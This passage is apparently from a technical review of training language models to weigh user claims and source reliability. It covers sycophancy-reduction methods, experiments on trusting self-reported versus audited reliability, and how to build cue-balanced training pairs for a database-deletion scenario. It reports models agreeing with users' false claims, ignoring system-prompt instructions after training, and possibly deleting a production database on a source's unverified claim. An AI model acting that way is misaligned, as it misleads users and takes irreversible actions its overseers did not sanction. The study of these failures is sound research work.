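No version came close to being selective, which the researchers defined as reducing the influence of right hints at most half as much as that of wrong ones. The Bayes and gold targets preserved more of the influence of right hints, but also of wrong ones. Varying the hint's position made the model ignore hints almost everywhere, including right ones, and lowered its accuracy without hints from 45% to 37%. On Llama, varying the position helped with hints at the end but halved the improvement for hints at the start.

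The response-only version barely depended on position, even though every training hint came first. The narrow effect of standard BCT may come partly from training on the words of the question. However, the response-only version also used a learning rate ten times higher and left out the general instruction data, so the change in loss may not explain the difference.

The Bayes and gold versions weren't ideal tests of correctness-aware training. The Bayes targets assumed that 80% of hints were right when about 80% were wrong, and they gave wrong hints as much weight as right ones. The gold targets were always correct, but by the paper's figures, hints were still wrong in about two thirds of the remaining examples. None of the versions had hints that were right half the time, as EIT's were.

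The gold version did show slight selectivity in the comparison on identical questions. Gemma went from following 61% of right hints and 58% of wrong ones to following 21% of right hints and 11% of wrong ones.

### Agreeing with users who are right

Larger reasoning models show a similar loss. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A system prompt told the models to keep the user happy by agreeing. Most training examples were questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly when the user suggested a false answer. Tang and Khanna trained each model to give its answer to the plain question in both cases, much as BCT does.

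Training models to ignore a hint nearly eliminated agreement with false claims. But when users suggested the right answer, QwQ's agreement fell from 91.5% to 76.3%, and R1's fell from 88.9% to 50.0%.

The paper's own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and refuses to give in. It also mixes in examples of following harmless instructions. Agreement with correct users stayed about as low, at 77.0% and 52.8%. The table splits PACT's results by whether the model could answer the question without the user's suggestion.

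| Could the model answer alone? | User's suggestion | QwQ: before → after | R1: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 95% → 91% | 96% → 77% |
| No | Right | 82% → 30% | 81% → 25% |
| No | Wrong | 58% → 4% | 45% → 2% |

The models mostly still agreed with correct users when they knew the answer. When they didn't, QwQ became 52 points less likely to accept a right suggestion and 54 points less likely to accept a wrong one. Tang and Khanna argue that the model can't tell the two apart on these questions, so refusing to defer is a reasonable policy. The figures from before training suggest that it could to some extent, since both models accepted right suggestions much more often than wrong ones. (Part of that gap may come from questions that a model sometimes gets right by itself.)

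The training data may explain the loss just as well as the method does. Every user in the sycophancy examples was wrong, so accepting a user's suggestion was never the right response in that data.

Training on the plain answers alone also made the models ignore other parts of the prompt. QwQ followed system prompt instructions to keep a secret in 27 of 30 cases before training and in 2 of 30 afterwards. Its compliance with simple formatting instructions fell from 94% to 75%. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The pressure to agree had been in the system prompt, and the models seem to have learned to disregard system prompts more generally.

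PACT restored both abilities, but the acknowledgment alone wasn't enough. With only the acknowledgment, QwQ mentioned the user in nearly all of its reasoning but kept only 9 of the 30 secrets. Adding examples of harmless instructions raised that to 28. As with the SFT model's talk of independence, a model can learn to write that it has noticed something without using that information properly.

The improvement was also easy to undo. After ten training steps on examples of giving way to the user, the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as repeating the user's false claim rose from 3% to 59% for QwQ and from 7% to 79% for R1. A developer who trains on other data after the deference pairs should repeat the tests afterward.

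### A hint about the backup

No experiment has compared EIT with consistency training on the same data. EIT rewards correct answers, but it also uses balanced hints, two options instead of several, and different models. Any of these differences could explain why correct hints still helped in one study but not in the other. Most models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the tests had short factual answers, usually a single letter. An agent that reads a report before acting may behave differently.

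Still, the difference in targets matters for deference pairs. If the user in the backup scenario adds, "I'm fairly sure the backups are fine," consistency training would teach the model to make the same decision it makes without that sentence. If the model has misread the report and the user is right, the training reinforces the misreading. The main advantage of consistency training is that it needs no labels, but deference pairs already have them, so training toward the correct decision makes more sense.

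The developer should then pair each version of the user's remark with each state of the backup, placing the remark before the report in some examples and after it in others. The same messages should contain ordinary instructions that the model has to follow, such as keeping the log files, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore what the user writes.

Even this would teach the model only to ignore the hint, because nothing in the prompt would distinguish good hints from bad ones. To learn to judge hints, a model needs examples that include evidence of whether the hint is right, such as the user's past record or a log that supports the claim.

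## Learning when a source deserves to be believed

A source's track record can help a model decide whether to accept a claim it can't check. Yang and Yeung built training data in which each source states how often it is right, and tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could learn to accept claims from reliable sources and reject claims from unreliable ones.

Their examples are small puzzles with two possible answers, A and B, which start out equally likely. The prompt lists some clues and the reliability of each, so anyone can calculate how confident the model should be. Suppose one clue points to A and is right 80% of the time, while another points to B and is right 60% of the time. The odds in favor of A are 4 (0.8/0.2) divided by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

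When someone asserts the opposite of the model's answer, the model should keep its answer if the assertion is only social pressure or if the source is right no more than half the time. It should change its answer if the source is reliable enough.

### Why ordinary labels can't teach reliability

Training data for reducing sycophancy often contain two kinds of example. In one, a user simply insists, and the preferred response keeps the original answer. In the other, someone gives testimony with a reason, and the preferred response changes the answer. The training loss adds up one term for each example:

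loss = sum of ℓ(prompt, preferred response, rejected response)

Nothing in this sum depends on whether a source was actually reliable. If we swapped the reliable and unreliable sources but kept the prompts and responses the same, training would produce exactly the same model, so it can't be teaching the model which sources to believe. Statisticians would call a source's reliability non-identifiable here, because no amount of this data can reveal it.

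The argument strictly applies only when nothing in the prompt indicates how reliable a source is. When the prompt does state a source's reliability, a model could in principle use it. But if all the testimony in the training data calls for a change of answer, "accept testimony" fits the data as well as "accept reliable testimony". Yang and Yeung therefore treat the consequences as something to measure, not as a proven theorem.

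They measured these by varying how heavily Qwen's training weighted the examples that call for a change of answer. The table shows how often each model did the right thing, averaged over two training runs. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

| Weight on changing the answer | Resists pressure | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects a coin-toss source | Sum for the two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
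| 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| No training | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| No training, rule stated in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.32 |

As acceptance of reliable sources rises from 0.00 to 0.97, rejection of uninformative ones falls from 0.85 to 0.00. The two rates would add up to 1 for a model that followed both kinds of source equally often. For the trained models the sum is between 0.84 and 1.08, so they barely distinguish the sources, if at all. Unreadable responses count as wrong, which may explain why some sums are below 1. The untrained model's sum is 1.19, so it had a modest ability to tell the sources apart, and this training removed most or all of it.

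This is a more specific problem than the trade-off Ma and colleagues sometimes found under joint training. Their models had to learn two different skills, whereas here the model needs only one and can fit the training data without learning it.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found a milder version of the effect in a small transformer trained from scratch. They first taught it that hints from one source were informative and hints from another were worthless. Then they rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint. The model began to follow the worthless source substantially, but still followed the informative one more. Rewarding a model regardless of a source's reliability therefore doesn't always erase a distinction it has already learned.

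### A rule that needs two numbers

The repaired data make the correct response depend on reliability. A source contradicts the model and states that it reports the right answer with probability r and the wrong one with probability 1 − r. If the model's confidence in its own answer is p, Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the model was right = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

These odds fall below 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should change its answer only if the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence.

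Suppose a source has r = 0.75. If p = 0.70, the odds that the model's answer is right are now 2.33 × 0.33 = 0.78, or a 44% chance, so the model should change it. If p = 0.80, the odds are 4 × 0.33 = 1.33, or a 57% chance, so the model should keep it. The source's statement is the same in both cases, so any rule based only on r must get one of them wrong.

The table extends this to other values.

| Source's stated reliability (r) | p = 0.60 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.90 |
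|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 0.65 | Change | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 0.75 | Change | Change | Keep | Keep |
| 0.85 | Change | Change | Change | Keep |

A rule based on r alone must give the same answer across each row, so it can get at most 12 of these 16 cases right. A rule based on p alone has the same limit. Similarly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same outside evidence can help a model on problems it finds hard and hurt it on problems it can already solve.

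Without special training, models take some account of a source's stated reliability, but small models do it badly. Guo and colleagues gave two models with about 2 billion parameters hints on four-option questions and varied the stated accuracy of the source. By Bayes' rule, raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should raise the log-odds of the hinted answer by 5.89. They rose by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models moved toward the hinted answer even when the prompt said the source was never right.

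### What the model learned

Yang and Yeung trained Qwen with DPO on a balanced mixture of these examples, along with examples of plain pressure and of sources described in words as reliable or unreliable. Over three runs, it decided correctly in an average of 84% of the puzzles with a stated r, up from 64% before training. In the earlier three-part test, it always accepted reliable sources, always rejected coin-toss sources, and resisted pressure about 74% of the time. It scored 86% on a new set of puzzles not used to develop the method. The same kind of training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 87%, although one of its three runs reached only 74%.

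An accuracy of 84% doesn't by itself show that the model compares r with p. The training data used six values of r from 0.50 to 0.95. If the four levels of confidence are equally common, a model could ignore its own confidence, change its answer whenever r was at least 0.80, and still be right about 83% of the time on those values.

The model's threshold, the value of r at which it changes its answer half the time, is better evidence. Under a rule based on r alone, the threshold would be the same at every level of confidence. Averaged over the three runs, it was about 0.75 when p was around 0.60 and 0.89 when p was around 0.90. The model does require more from a source when it has more reason to be confident, but the threshold rose by only 0.14, while the correct rule would raise it by 0.30. The model therefore adjusts for its own confidence about half as much as it should. Yang and Yeung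 describe a general bias of about 0.1 toward the model keeping its answer, but by these figures the bias is largest when the model is least sure.

They also tested values and wordings that were absent from the training data:

- **Unseen values of r.** On the four values in the table above, accuracy was 66%. If the levels of confidence are equally common, a model that never changed its answer would score 63%, so this is weak evidence that the rule transfers. These are hard cases, since r is always within 0.05 of some level of p.
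- **Percentages.** Training used only decimals such as 0.75. When the source instead said it was "correct 75% of the time", accuracy was 81%.
- **Frequencies.** When the source said it was right on about 3 of 4 comparable cases, accuracy fell to 43%, worse than a coin toss.

The failure on frequencies matters because track records often come as counts, such as 11 successful restores out of 12. A model that had learned what reliability means should have little trouble with counts, but this one seems to have learned to read a number in a familiar format and compare it roughly with its own confidence.

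### Do the two halves have to match?

The controls suggest which parts of the recipe mattered. All of them used Qwen and the puzzles with a stated r.

| Training | Accuracy | Does the threshold rise with the model's confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | No clear threshold |
| None, rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 | Yes, but unevenly |
| DPO, matched puzzles | 0.85 | Yes |
| DPO, unmatched puzzles | 0.80 | Yes |
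| IPO, matched puzzles | 0.86 | Yes |
| SFT, matched puzzles | 0.50 | No |

In the matched data, the same puzzle appeared once with a source worth believing and once with a source that wasn't, as in a deference pair. In the unmatched data, the examples where the correct action was to change the answer came from different puzzles than those where it was to keep the answer, but the overall mix of clues, reliabilities and correct actions was nearly the same. Accuracy was only 5 points lower with the unmatched data, so pairing examples on the same puzzle wasn't necessary.

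DPO compares two responses to one prompt and never compares two prompts, so the loss on one example doesn't depend on whether another example in the data closely matches it. Across the data set, only the right combination of r and p should predict the correct action.

Developers may still need to match their deference pairs. These puzzles come from fixed templates, so the two groups of examples have little chance to differ in tone, length or vocabulary. A generator that writes free-form conversations will introduce such differences, and matching is a simple way to limit them. In Xue and colleagues' work on refusal training, harmless examples lost most of their benefit when they no longer closely resembled the harmful ones. Matching therefore seems to be one way to keep shortcut cues out of the data, and developers could in principle use others.

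IPO (identity preference optimization) trains on the same preferred and rejected responses as DPO but with a different loss, so the result doesn't depend on DPO's loss. SFT on the preferred responses alone failed completely, perhaps because the decision is only a small part of each response and so has little weight in the SFT loss, as in the first section. Preference optimization instead compares two responses that differ mainly in the decision.

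Yang and Yeung conclude that preference optimization is necessary, but one failed SFT recipe is not enough to show that. Their earlier companion paper on the same kind of puzzle, *Resist and Update* (2026), reports that SFT could teach a model to handle both pressure and evidence on familiar material if the data spelled out the right response to each. This required more resources, and the model showed signs of memorizing the templates. After SFT on resistance alone, the model withstood every new form of pressure but updated on real evidence only 1% of the time.

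### Prestige against accuracy

A source's prestige could be a shortcut cue, because experts are usually more reliable than strangers. To separate prestige from reliability, Yang and Yeung wrote cases in which a senior expert had an audited accuracy of 50% and an anonymous commenter had 90%. The trained model kept its answer 85% of the time when the inaccurate expert disagreed, compared with 44% for the untrained model.

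The anonymous commenter cases are a harder test than the expert cases, which a model could pass just by learning to keep its answer. With the commenter, the trained model changed its answer less often than it should have. This bias toward keeping its answer probably accounts for some of its success against the expert, but it can't account for all of it, because the same model accepted reliable sources every time in the three-part test.

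Results from other studies differ on how much prestige sways models without such training. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that endorsements changed models' answers more when the endorser's stated expertise was higher, whether the endorsement was right or wrong. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, one reasoning model also became more confident in the mistake. However, Seo and colleagues found almost no effect when users claimed expertise for themselves. In the companion paper's puzzles, changing a person's prestige never changed the model's answer. The effect seems to depend heavily on who has the prestige and how the prompt presents it.

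### Popularity and a scientific manner

Yang and Yeung cite two other 2026 studies as reasons to worry that models respond to the wrong signs of reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models trust popular sources more than reliable ones. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a news site gave a different figure, and recorded how far the model's answer moved. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was scored by combining existing ratings. The researchers assigned claims to sites independently of whether the claims were true.

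The size of the change was only weakly correlated with a site's popularity (0.07) and its reliability (0.03). When the same claim came from two different sites, models changed more in response to the more reliable one only 51% to 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at recognizing true claims but no better at recognizing reliable sources.

The models had some knowledge of which sites were reliable. When the prompt told them to rate each site's reliability before answering, their ratings correlated with the real scores at 0.41. Their answers then only partly followed their own ratings (0.46). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. That would make popularity a shortcut cue, but the study didn't train any models, so it can't show where the preference came from. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that models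 favor popular sources when two sources conflict. The models ranked governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals, which may often be sensible.

In the second study, *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) examined how models respond to a source that sounds scientific. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources offered conflicting estimates, for example of how many customers a company retains. They varied how one source, an analyst, supported an estimate that the others disputed. In one version, the analyst described a suitable method and gave valid statistics. In another, the statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. The correct interval would be about 73.3% to 76.7%.

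Adding valid statistics to the description of the method moved the models' estimates closer to the analyst's, and adding impossible ones moved them about 74% as far. When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but in the chat, three Claude models questioned it in only 15% to 29% of cases. Even when they questioned it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three quarters of the time.

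A scientific manner had little influence when the technical jargon didn't suit the task, so the models responded to whether the method sounded appropriate, without checking the numbers.

Pradhan and Goley also added a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make to the prompt. They report that this produced blanket skepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. For some models, though, their figures suggest a little more selectivity. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones.

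The researchers tracked the same behavior through the training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. After SFT, the model's reliance on the analyst was 0.44 higher on the same scale when the method was suitable than when it was jargon. After the last round of reinforcement learning, this difference was 0.61. The difference in reliance between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Later training made the model more sensitive to whether the method was suitable but did not teach it to check the figures.

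A generator could easily build this cue into deference pairs by writing neat, technical backup reports for the comply half and vague ones for the push-back half. A developer can counter it with reports that look professional but don't make sense, such as one listing a successful test restore dated the day before the backup.

### When a source misstates its own record

Throughout Yang and Yeung's training data, the reliability figure a source gives for itself determines the correct answer. To test what happens when that figure is false, they had an independent audit state the source's real reliability, then had the source claim a different figure that would lead the model to the wrong decision if the model relied on it.

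The trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. This may be because the source's claim came last, closer to the decision. But when the researchers put the audit last, the model followed it only 56% of the time, and its decisions were no longer clearly related to the source's reliability.

Yang and Yeung call this a scoped limitation. In their view, the model learned to weigh reliability against its own confidence, but only the reliability a source states in its own testimony. They argue that this isn't a surface shortcut, because the model handles percentages and compares them with its own confidence instead of reacting to a fixed phrase. No training example contained two conflicting figures, so the model had no opportunity to learn which to prefer.

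Alternatively, self-reported reliability may have become a new shortcut cue. The audit test is in effect a cue-swapped test, and the model fails it as a model that relies on a shortcut would. It scores 84% when sources describe themselves accurately and 25% when they don't. The successful transfer to percentages shows that the model uses the size of the number, but not that it takes into account where the number came from. Even its success against prestigious experts depends on self-reported reliability, since the "audited" accuracy in those cases was part of the source's own testimony.

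Which reading is right depends on what counts as the deciding fact. In the benchmark, it is the stated value of r, which the model learned to use. In real conversations, it is the source's actual reliability. A self-description is only evidence of that, and a dishonest or careless source can get it wrong. The second reading is more useful to anyone deploying the model. The untrained model's 46% was close to guessing, so training probably didn't destroy an ability to use audits. It turned rough indifference between the self-reported and audited figures into a strong preference for the self-reported one, which is less trustworthy.

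Other models may have a similar weakness without this training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that frontier models were especially likely to adopt an answer returned directly by a lookup tool. But when a user merely said that the tool had returned that answer, most of the models shifted toward it nearly as much. An assistant that does this might treat a user's statement that "the backup report says we're fine" almost like the report itself.

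Some evidence suggests that models can use an independent record. The companion paper describes a method that changes a model's internal state while it answers, without training it. The method runs the model on a version of the prompt without the pressure, then copies part of the resulting state into the run with the pressure. When a source's history conflicted with a label calling it reliable or unreliable, the model still made the decision that the history supported in at least 90% of cases. This result isn't directly comparable to the audit test, because the conflicting label was a word instead of a number. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which parts of the prompt are pressure and remove them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that models can base their trust on a record of past interactions.

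Yang and Yeung say that teaching their model to use an audit would require training examples in which the audit contradicts the source's claim about its own reliability. This is the same remedy as for tone. The source would understate its reliability in some examples and overstate it in others, and the correct answer would always follow the audit. The model would also need examples in which only the source gives a figure, or it might learn to ignore self-descriptions.

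### From puzzles to deletions

The rule that r must exceed p assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is rarely true of a deletion. Suppose an assistant can't see the backup report and is 70% sure that no usable backup exists. A monitoring tool that is right 95% of the time reports that there is one. Since 0.95 is greater than 0.70, under the rule the assistant should change its mind. But by the same arithmetic as before, the chance that no usable backup exists is still 11%.

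In the earlier example with one hour of saved work, deleting a test database was worthwhile only if that chance was below 5%, and deleting a production database only if it was below 0.05%. The tool would have to be right about 97.8% of the time in the first case and 99.98% in the second. Few sources can demonstrate such a record, and a model that treats a claimed 99.98% as a demonstrated one would delete the database based on the claim alone. Deference pairs for such cases should reward the assistant for opening the backup report, even when the source has a good record.

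## Building and checking a set of pairs

A developer who wants to keep several cues out of a set of deference pairs has to plan for all of them at once, because cues that look harmless individually can still reveal the label together, as the user's age and opinion did in the planted-cue experiment. Suppose that in the backup scenario the developer worries about five cues, each with two settings.

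| Cue | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "This database can go." | "I think this database can go?" |
| Politeness | "Could you please delete it?" | "Delete it." |
| Length | Two sentences | Two sentences and a paragraph of background |
| Stakes words | "Production", "customers" | "Test", "sample data" |
| Generator | Language model A | Language model B |

Two settings for each of five cues make 32 combinations (2⁵). The developer writes a pair for each one, using the same combination in both halves. The backup is good in one half and bad in the other, so the full grid has 64 examples. Each circle below is one combination, used once with comply and once with push back. (The filled circles mark a smaller grid, explained further on.)

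| User's message | Production, A | Production, B | Test, A | Test, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, polite, short | ● | ○ | ○ | ● |
| Confident, polite, long | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |
| Confident, blunt, short | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |
| Confident, blunt, long | ● | ○ | ○ | ● |
| Hesitant, polite, short | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |
| Hesitant, polite, long | ● | ○ | ○ | ● |
| Hesitant, blunt, short | ● | ○ | ○ | ● |
| Hesitant, blunt, long | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |

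Any rule that uses only these five cues, however complicated, is right exactly half the time, because it gives the same answer to both examples in a circle. The grid also has no missing combination like the one in the guard-model data.

For a larger set, the developer writes more pairs per combination. A hundred pairs per combination would give 6,400 examples. If one half of a pair fails a quality check, the developer should drop both halves and write a new pair with the same combination, or the filtering will unbalance the set.

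### Random assignment and smaller grids

A simpler method is to toss a coin for every cue in every example. With 200 examples per label, the gap between how often a cue appears with comply and with push back has a standard error of:

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05

Chance alone can therefore leave a gap of about 10 percentage points (1.96 standard errors). For example, confident users might make up 55% of the comply examples and 45% of the push-back examples, which gives a cue-only accuracy of 55%. With five cues, there is about a 23% chance that at least one has a gap this large.

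Accidental correlations with the label are a bigger problem for combinations of cues than for single cues. A model that memorized the more common label for each of the 32 combinations would get about 61% of the 400 training examples right by chance.

If 32 combinations are too many, the developer can use fewer. Any selection, even a single combination, keeps the cue-only accuracy at 50% as long as both halves of each pair have the same combination. But if no example includes a hesitant user, the model isn't trained to ignore hesitation, so the selection should cover every cue evenly.

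One way to do this is to score each cue +1 or −1, with confident, polite, short, production and generator A each counting as +1, and multiply the five scores. The filled circles mark the 16 combinations whose product is +1. Each setting of each cue appears in eight of them, and any four cues appear in all 16 of their possible combinations.

Eight combinations can also work. The developer varies confidence, politeness and length freely, multiplies the scores for confidence and politeness to set the stakes words, and multiplies those for confidence and length to choose the generator. Any two cues still appear in all four combinations. But if the model makes more mistakes in testing on prompts containing the stakes word "production", the developer can't tell whether the cause is the word or the mix of confidence and politeness that always comes with it.

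Using the filled circles for comply and the empty ones for push back would save work, but it would be a mistake because all five cues together would always reveal the label. This would happen even though each cue, and every combination of two, three or four cues, would appear equally often on both sides. A five-way rule would probably be hard for a model to learn, but GPT-4o mini learned the two-way rule about age and opinion easily enough.

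### Writing the scene before choosing the fact

The grid covers only the cues that the developer listed. A generator that knows it is writing a case for refusal can give away the label in many other ways, such as by inventing a tired user or setting the scene late on a Friday. The developer can prevent this by not telling the generator which case it is writing:

1. A program picks a combination of cues.
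2. The generator writes the user's message and everything else in the scene, leaving a blank for the backup report.
3. The program makes two copies of the scene, then inserts a report of a good backup in one and a report of a bad backup in the other.
4. The program adds the target responses.

The scene is now word for word the same in both halves, so nothing in it can predict the label, including details nobody thought to list. The grid is still useful because it varies the scenes.

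Some scenes will settle the fact too early, for instance by having the user mention that the backups failed last week. A person or another model should check that each scene makes sense with both reports, and discard the whole pair if it doesn't.

The label can now leak only through the report and the responses. Each generator should write both kinds of report, and the two kinds should be similar in length, layout and number of negative words. For the responses, the developer can use the parallel wording or the tie-labeled comparisons described earlier.

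### Guessing the label with the fact hidden

Before training the model, the developer should train a separate classifier to predict comply or push back with the deciding fact hidden. Researchers developed this check for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. To make SNLI, a large collection of such examples, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label came before the text, as it does when a developer prompts a generator to write a push-back case.

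In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone. It predicted 67% of the labels correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had used a few easy tricks. To contradict a premise, they often added words such as "nobody" or "no". To write something that might be true, they added details, so half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens had the "neither" label.

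They also tested three inference models that took both sentences as input. The best one was right on 93.4% of the examples where the hypothesis alone had revealed the answer, but on only 72.7% of the rest. This suggests the model relied on the same cues, although some of the remaining examples may have been harder.

Language models leave even stronger cues to the label in their writing than people do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. The table shows how well two kinds of classifier predicted the label from the hypothesis alone. BERT is a small language model from 2018.

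| Author of the hypotheses | Word-counting classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by writing that the people in it were swimming in a pool, a phrase that appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. Many of the models' other telltale words came straight from their instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the example in those instructions had influenced the human workers too. A developer should therefore vary the examples in the generator's prompt or leave them out.

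Using a second generator helps less than it might seem, because generators leave similar cues in their text. A BERT classifier trained on hypotheses written by Llama scored 81% on those written by GPT-4. One trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on human-written ones.

In the backup scenario, the developer should hide only the lines of the report that say where the copy is, how old it is and whether a test restore worked. The classifier can then use the rest of the report, which could still contain a leak. Hiding the whole report is too easy a test because it leaves only the scene, which is identical in both halves of a pair. The classifier must then score exactly 50% on complete pairs, and any other result means a bug.

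Both halves of a pair have to go into the same data split. Otherwise, a classifier that memorizes a scene and its label in training will give that label to the held-out half, which always has the opposite label. Its score can then fall below 50% and hide a real leak.

The two halves of a pair are not independent, so the developer should take one at random from each test pair. With 1,000 independent examples, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. It will score above 52.6% only about one time in 20, so a score above about 53% signals a leak. This test can still miss small leaks. A cue that appears 4 percentage points more often on one side gives a true accuracy of only 52%, which the test would miss more often than not.

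A good score doesn't prove that the data are clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes data sets built with trivial patterns that no classifier could find from only part of the input. In the backup scenario, the report might repeat the user's exact name for the server in every comply half and use a different name in every push-back half. The model in training can learn this pattern, but the classifier can't if the lines hidden from it contain the user's name for the server.

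If the check finds a leak, deleting the examples that reveal the label may only reverse the leak. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate one of the other labels. They recommend balancing such cues across the labels instead, which is what crossing does.

### What edited pairs can fail to teach

Deference pairs resemble counterfactually augmented data, in which someone edits an example just enough to change its label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to make such edits to film reviews and SNLI examples. A word-counting classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on other original reviews but 51% on edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 84% on original reviews and 87%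 on edited ones.

The edits also removed the leak in SNLI. A classifier trained on the edited hypotheses without their premises did no better than always choosing the most common label. Some edits changed only the premise, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels, as the same scene does in a deference pair.

Editing can create its own cue. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Traces of editing did not reveal the label, because the workers had turned positive reviews negative as often as the reverse. But if a developer writes all the comply halves first and then edits them into push-back halves, every trace of editing becomes a sign that the model should push back. Writing the comply half first in half of the pairs and the push-back half first in the rest avoids both this cue and the authorship cue in contrastive revision.

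Later studies were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) suggest that this is because an edit changes one genuine reason for the label and leaves the others unchanged. The unchanged reasons then appear with both labels, so the model learns to ignore them along with the real shortcuts.

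In a simplified linear model where the misleading features are as strong as the genuine ones, training on edited pairs gives worse results than training on unedited data whenever the edits change less than about 77% of the genuine signal. Experiments on real text show the same thing for models trained on SNLI examples in which the edit only inserted words, then tested on examples edited in other ways.

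| Type of edit in the test | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Added or removed negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Joshi and He found that, with the amount of data held fixed, models trained on more types of edit did better on a different inference data set. They also found that the full set of edited data strengthened an existing cue, the link between negative words and contradiction. The workers had often created contradictions by adding "not", so models trained on their edits did worse on examples that contained a negative word but weren't contradictions.

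If every bad backup in the training data is bad because the copy is on the same volume as the database, the model could learn to check only the volume. It could then delete a database whose only separate copy is three months old. The developer should include several kinds of bad backup, such as copies that are out of date, incomplete, encrypted with a lost key or unable to pass a test restore. It would also be wise to keep one kind out of training and use it as a test.

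These results don't justify avoiding pairs altogether, because SNLI has half a million ordinary examples to compare them with, while a developer teaching a model when to delete databases has nothing similar. The results do suggest that another thousand pairs with the same kind of edit will add little.

### Testing the trained model

A leak in the data doesn't prove that the model learned to use it, so the remaining checks test the model itself. The table shows how four simple rules would score on a crossed test set. In the cue-swapped column, confident users have only bad backups and hesitant users have only good ones. Half of the bad backups in the test are on the same volume as the database, and the rest are bad for other reasons.

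| Model's rule | All examples | Cue-swapped | Both halves of a pair right | Complies when it should | Pushes back when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole report | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Comply with confident users | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Never delete anything | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Check only the volume | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The cue-swapped test comes first because it shows most clearly whether a model follows a particular cue. In crossed training data, tone doesn't predict whether the user is right, so there is no correlation to reverse. But the model may have relied on tone before this training, so the developer should run the test both ways, first with confident users always wrong and then with confident users always right.

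A low score can also mean that the scenarios are hard, so it needs a baseline. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) uses a suitable measure for multiple-choice questions:

gap = accuracy with the cue removed − accuracy with the cue on a wrong option

The paper compares this gap in two trained models, and would count a larger gap in the model exposed to the cue as evidence of a shortcut.

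The next check is to edit the fact alone and see whether the decision changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommended this for language data sets in general. The researchers had experts make small changes to test examples, usually ones that changed the correct answer, and counted a model as consistent only if it got every version right. For many of the data sets, writing around 1,000 such examples took about one person-week. Models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests.

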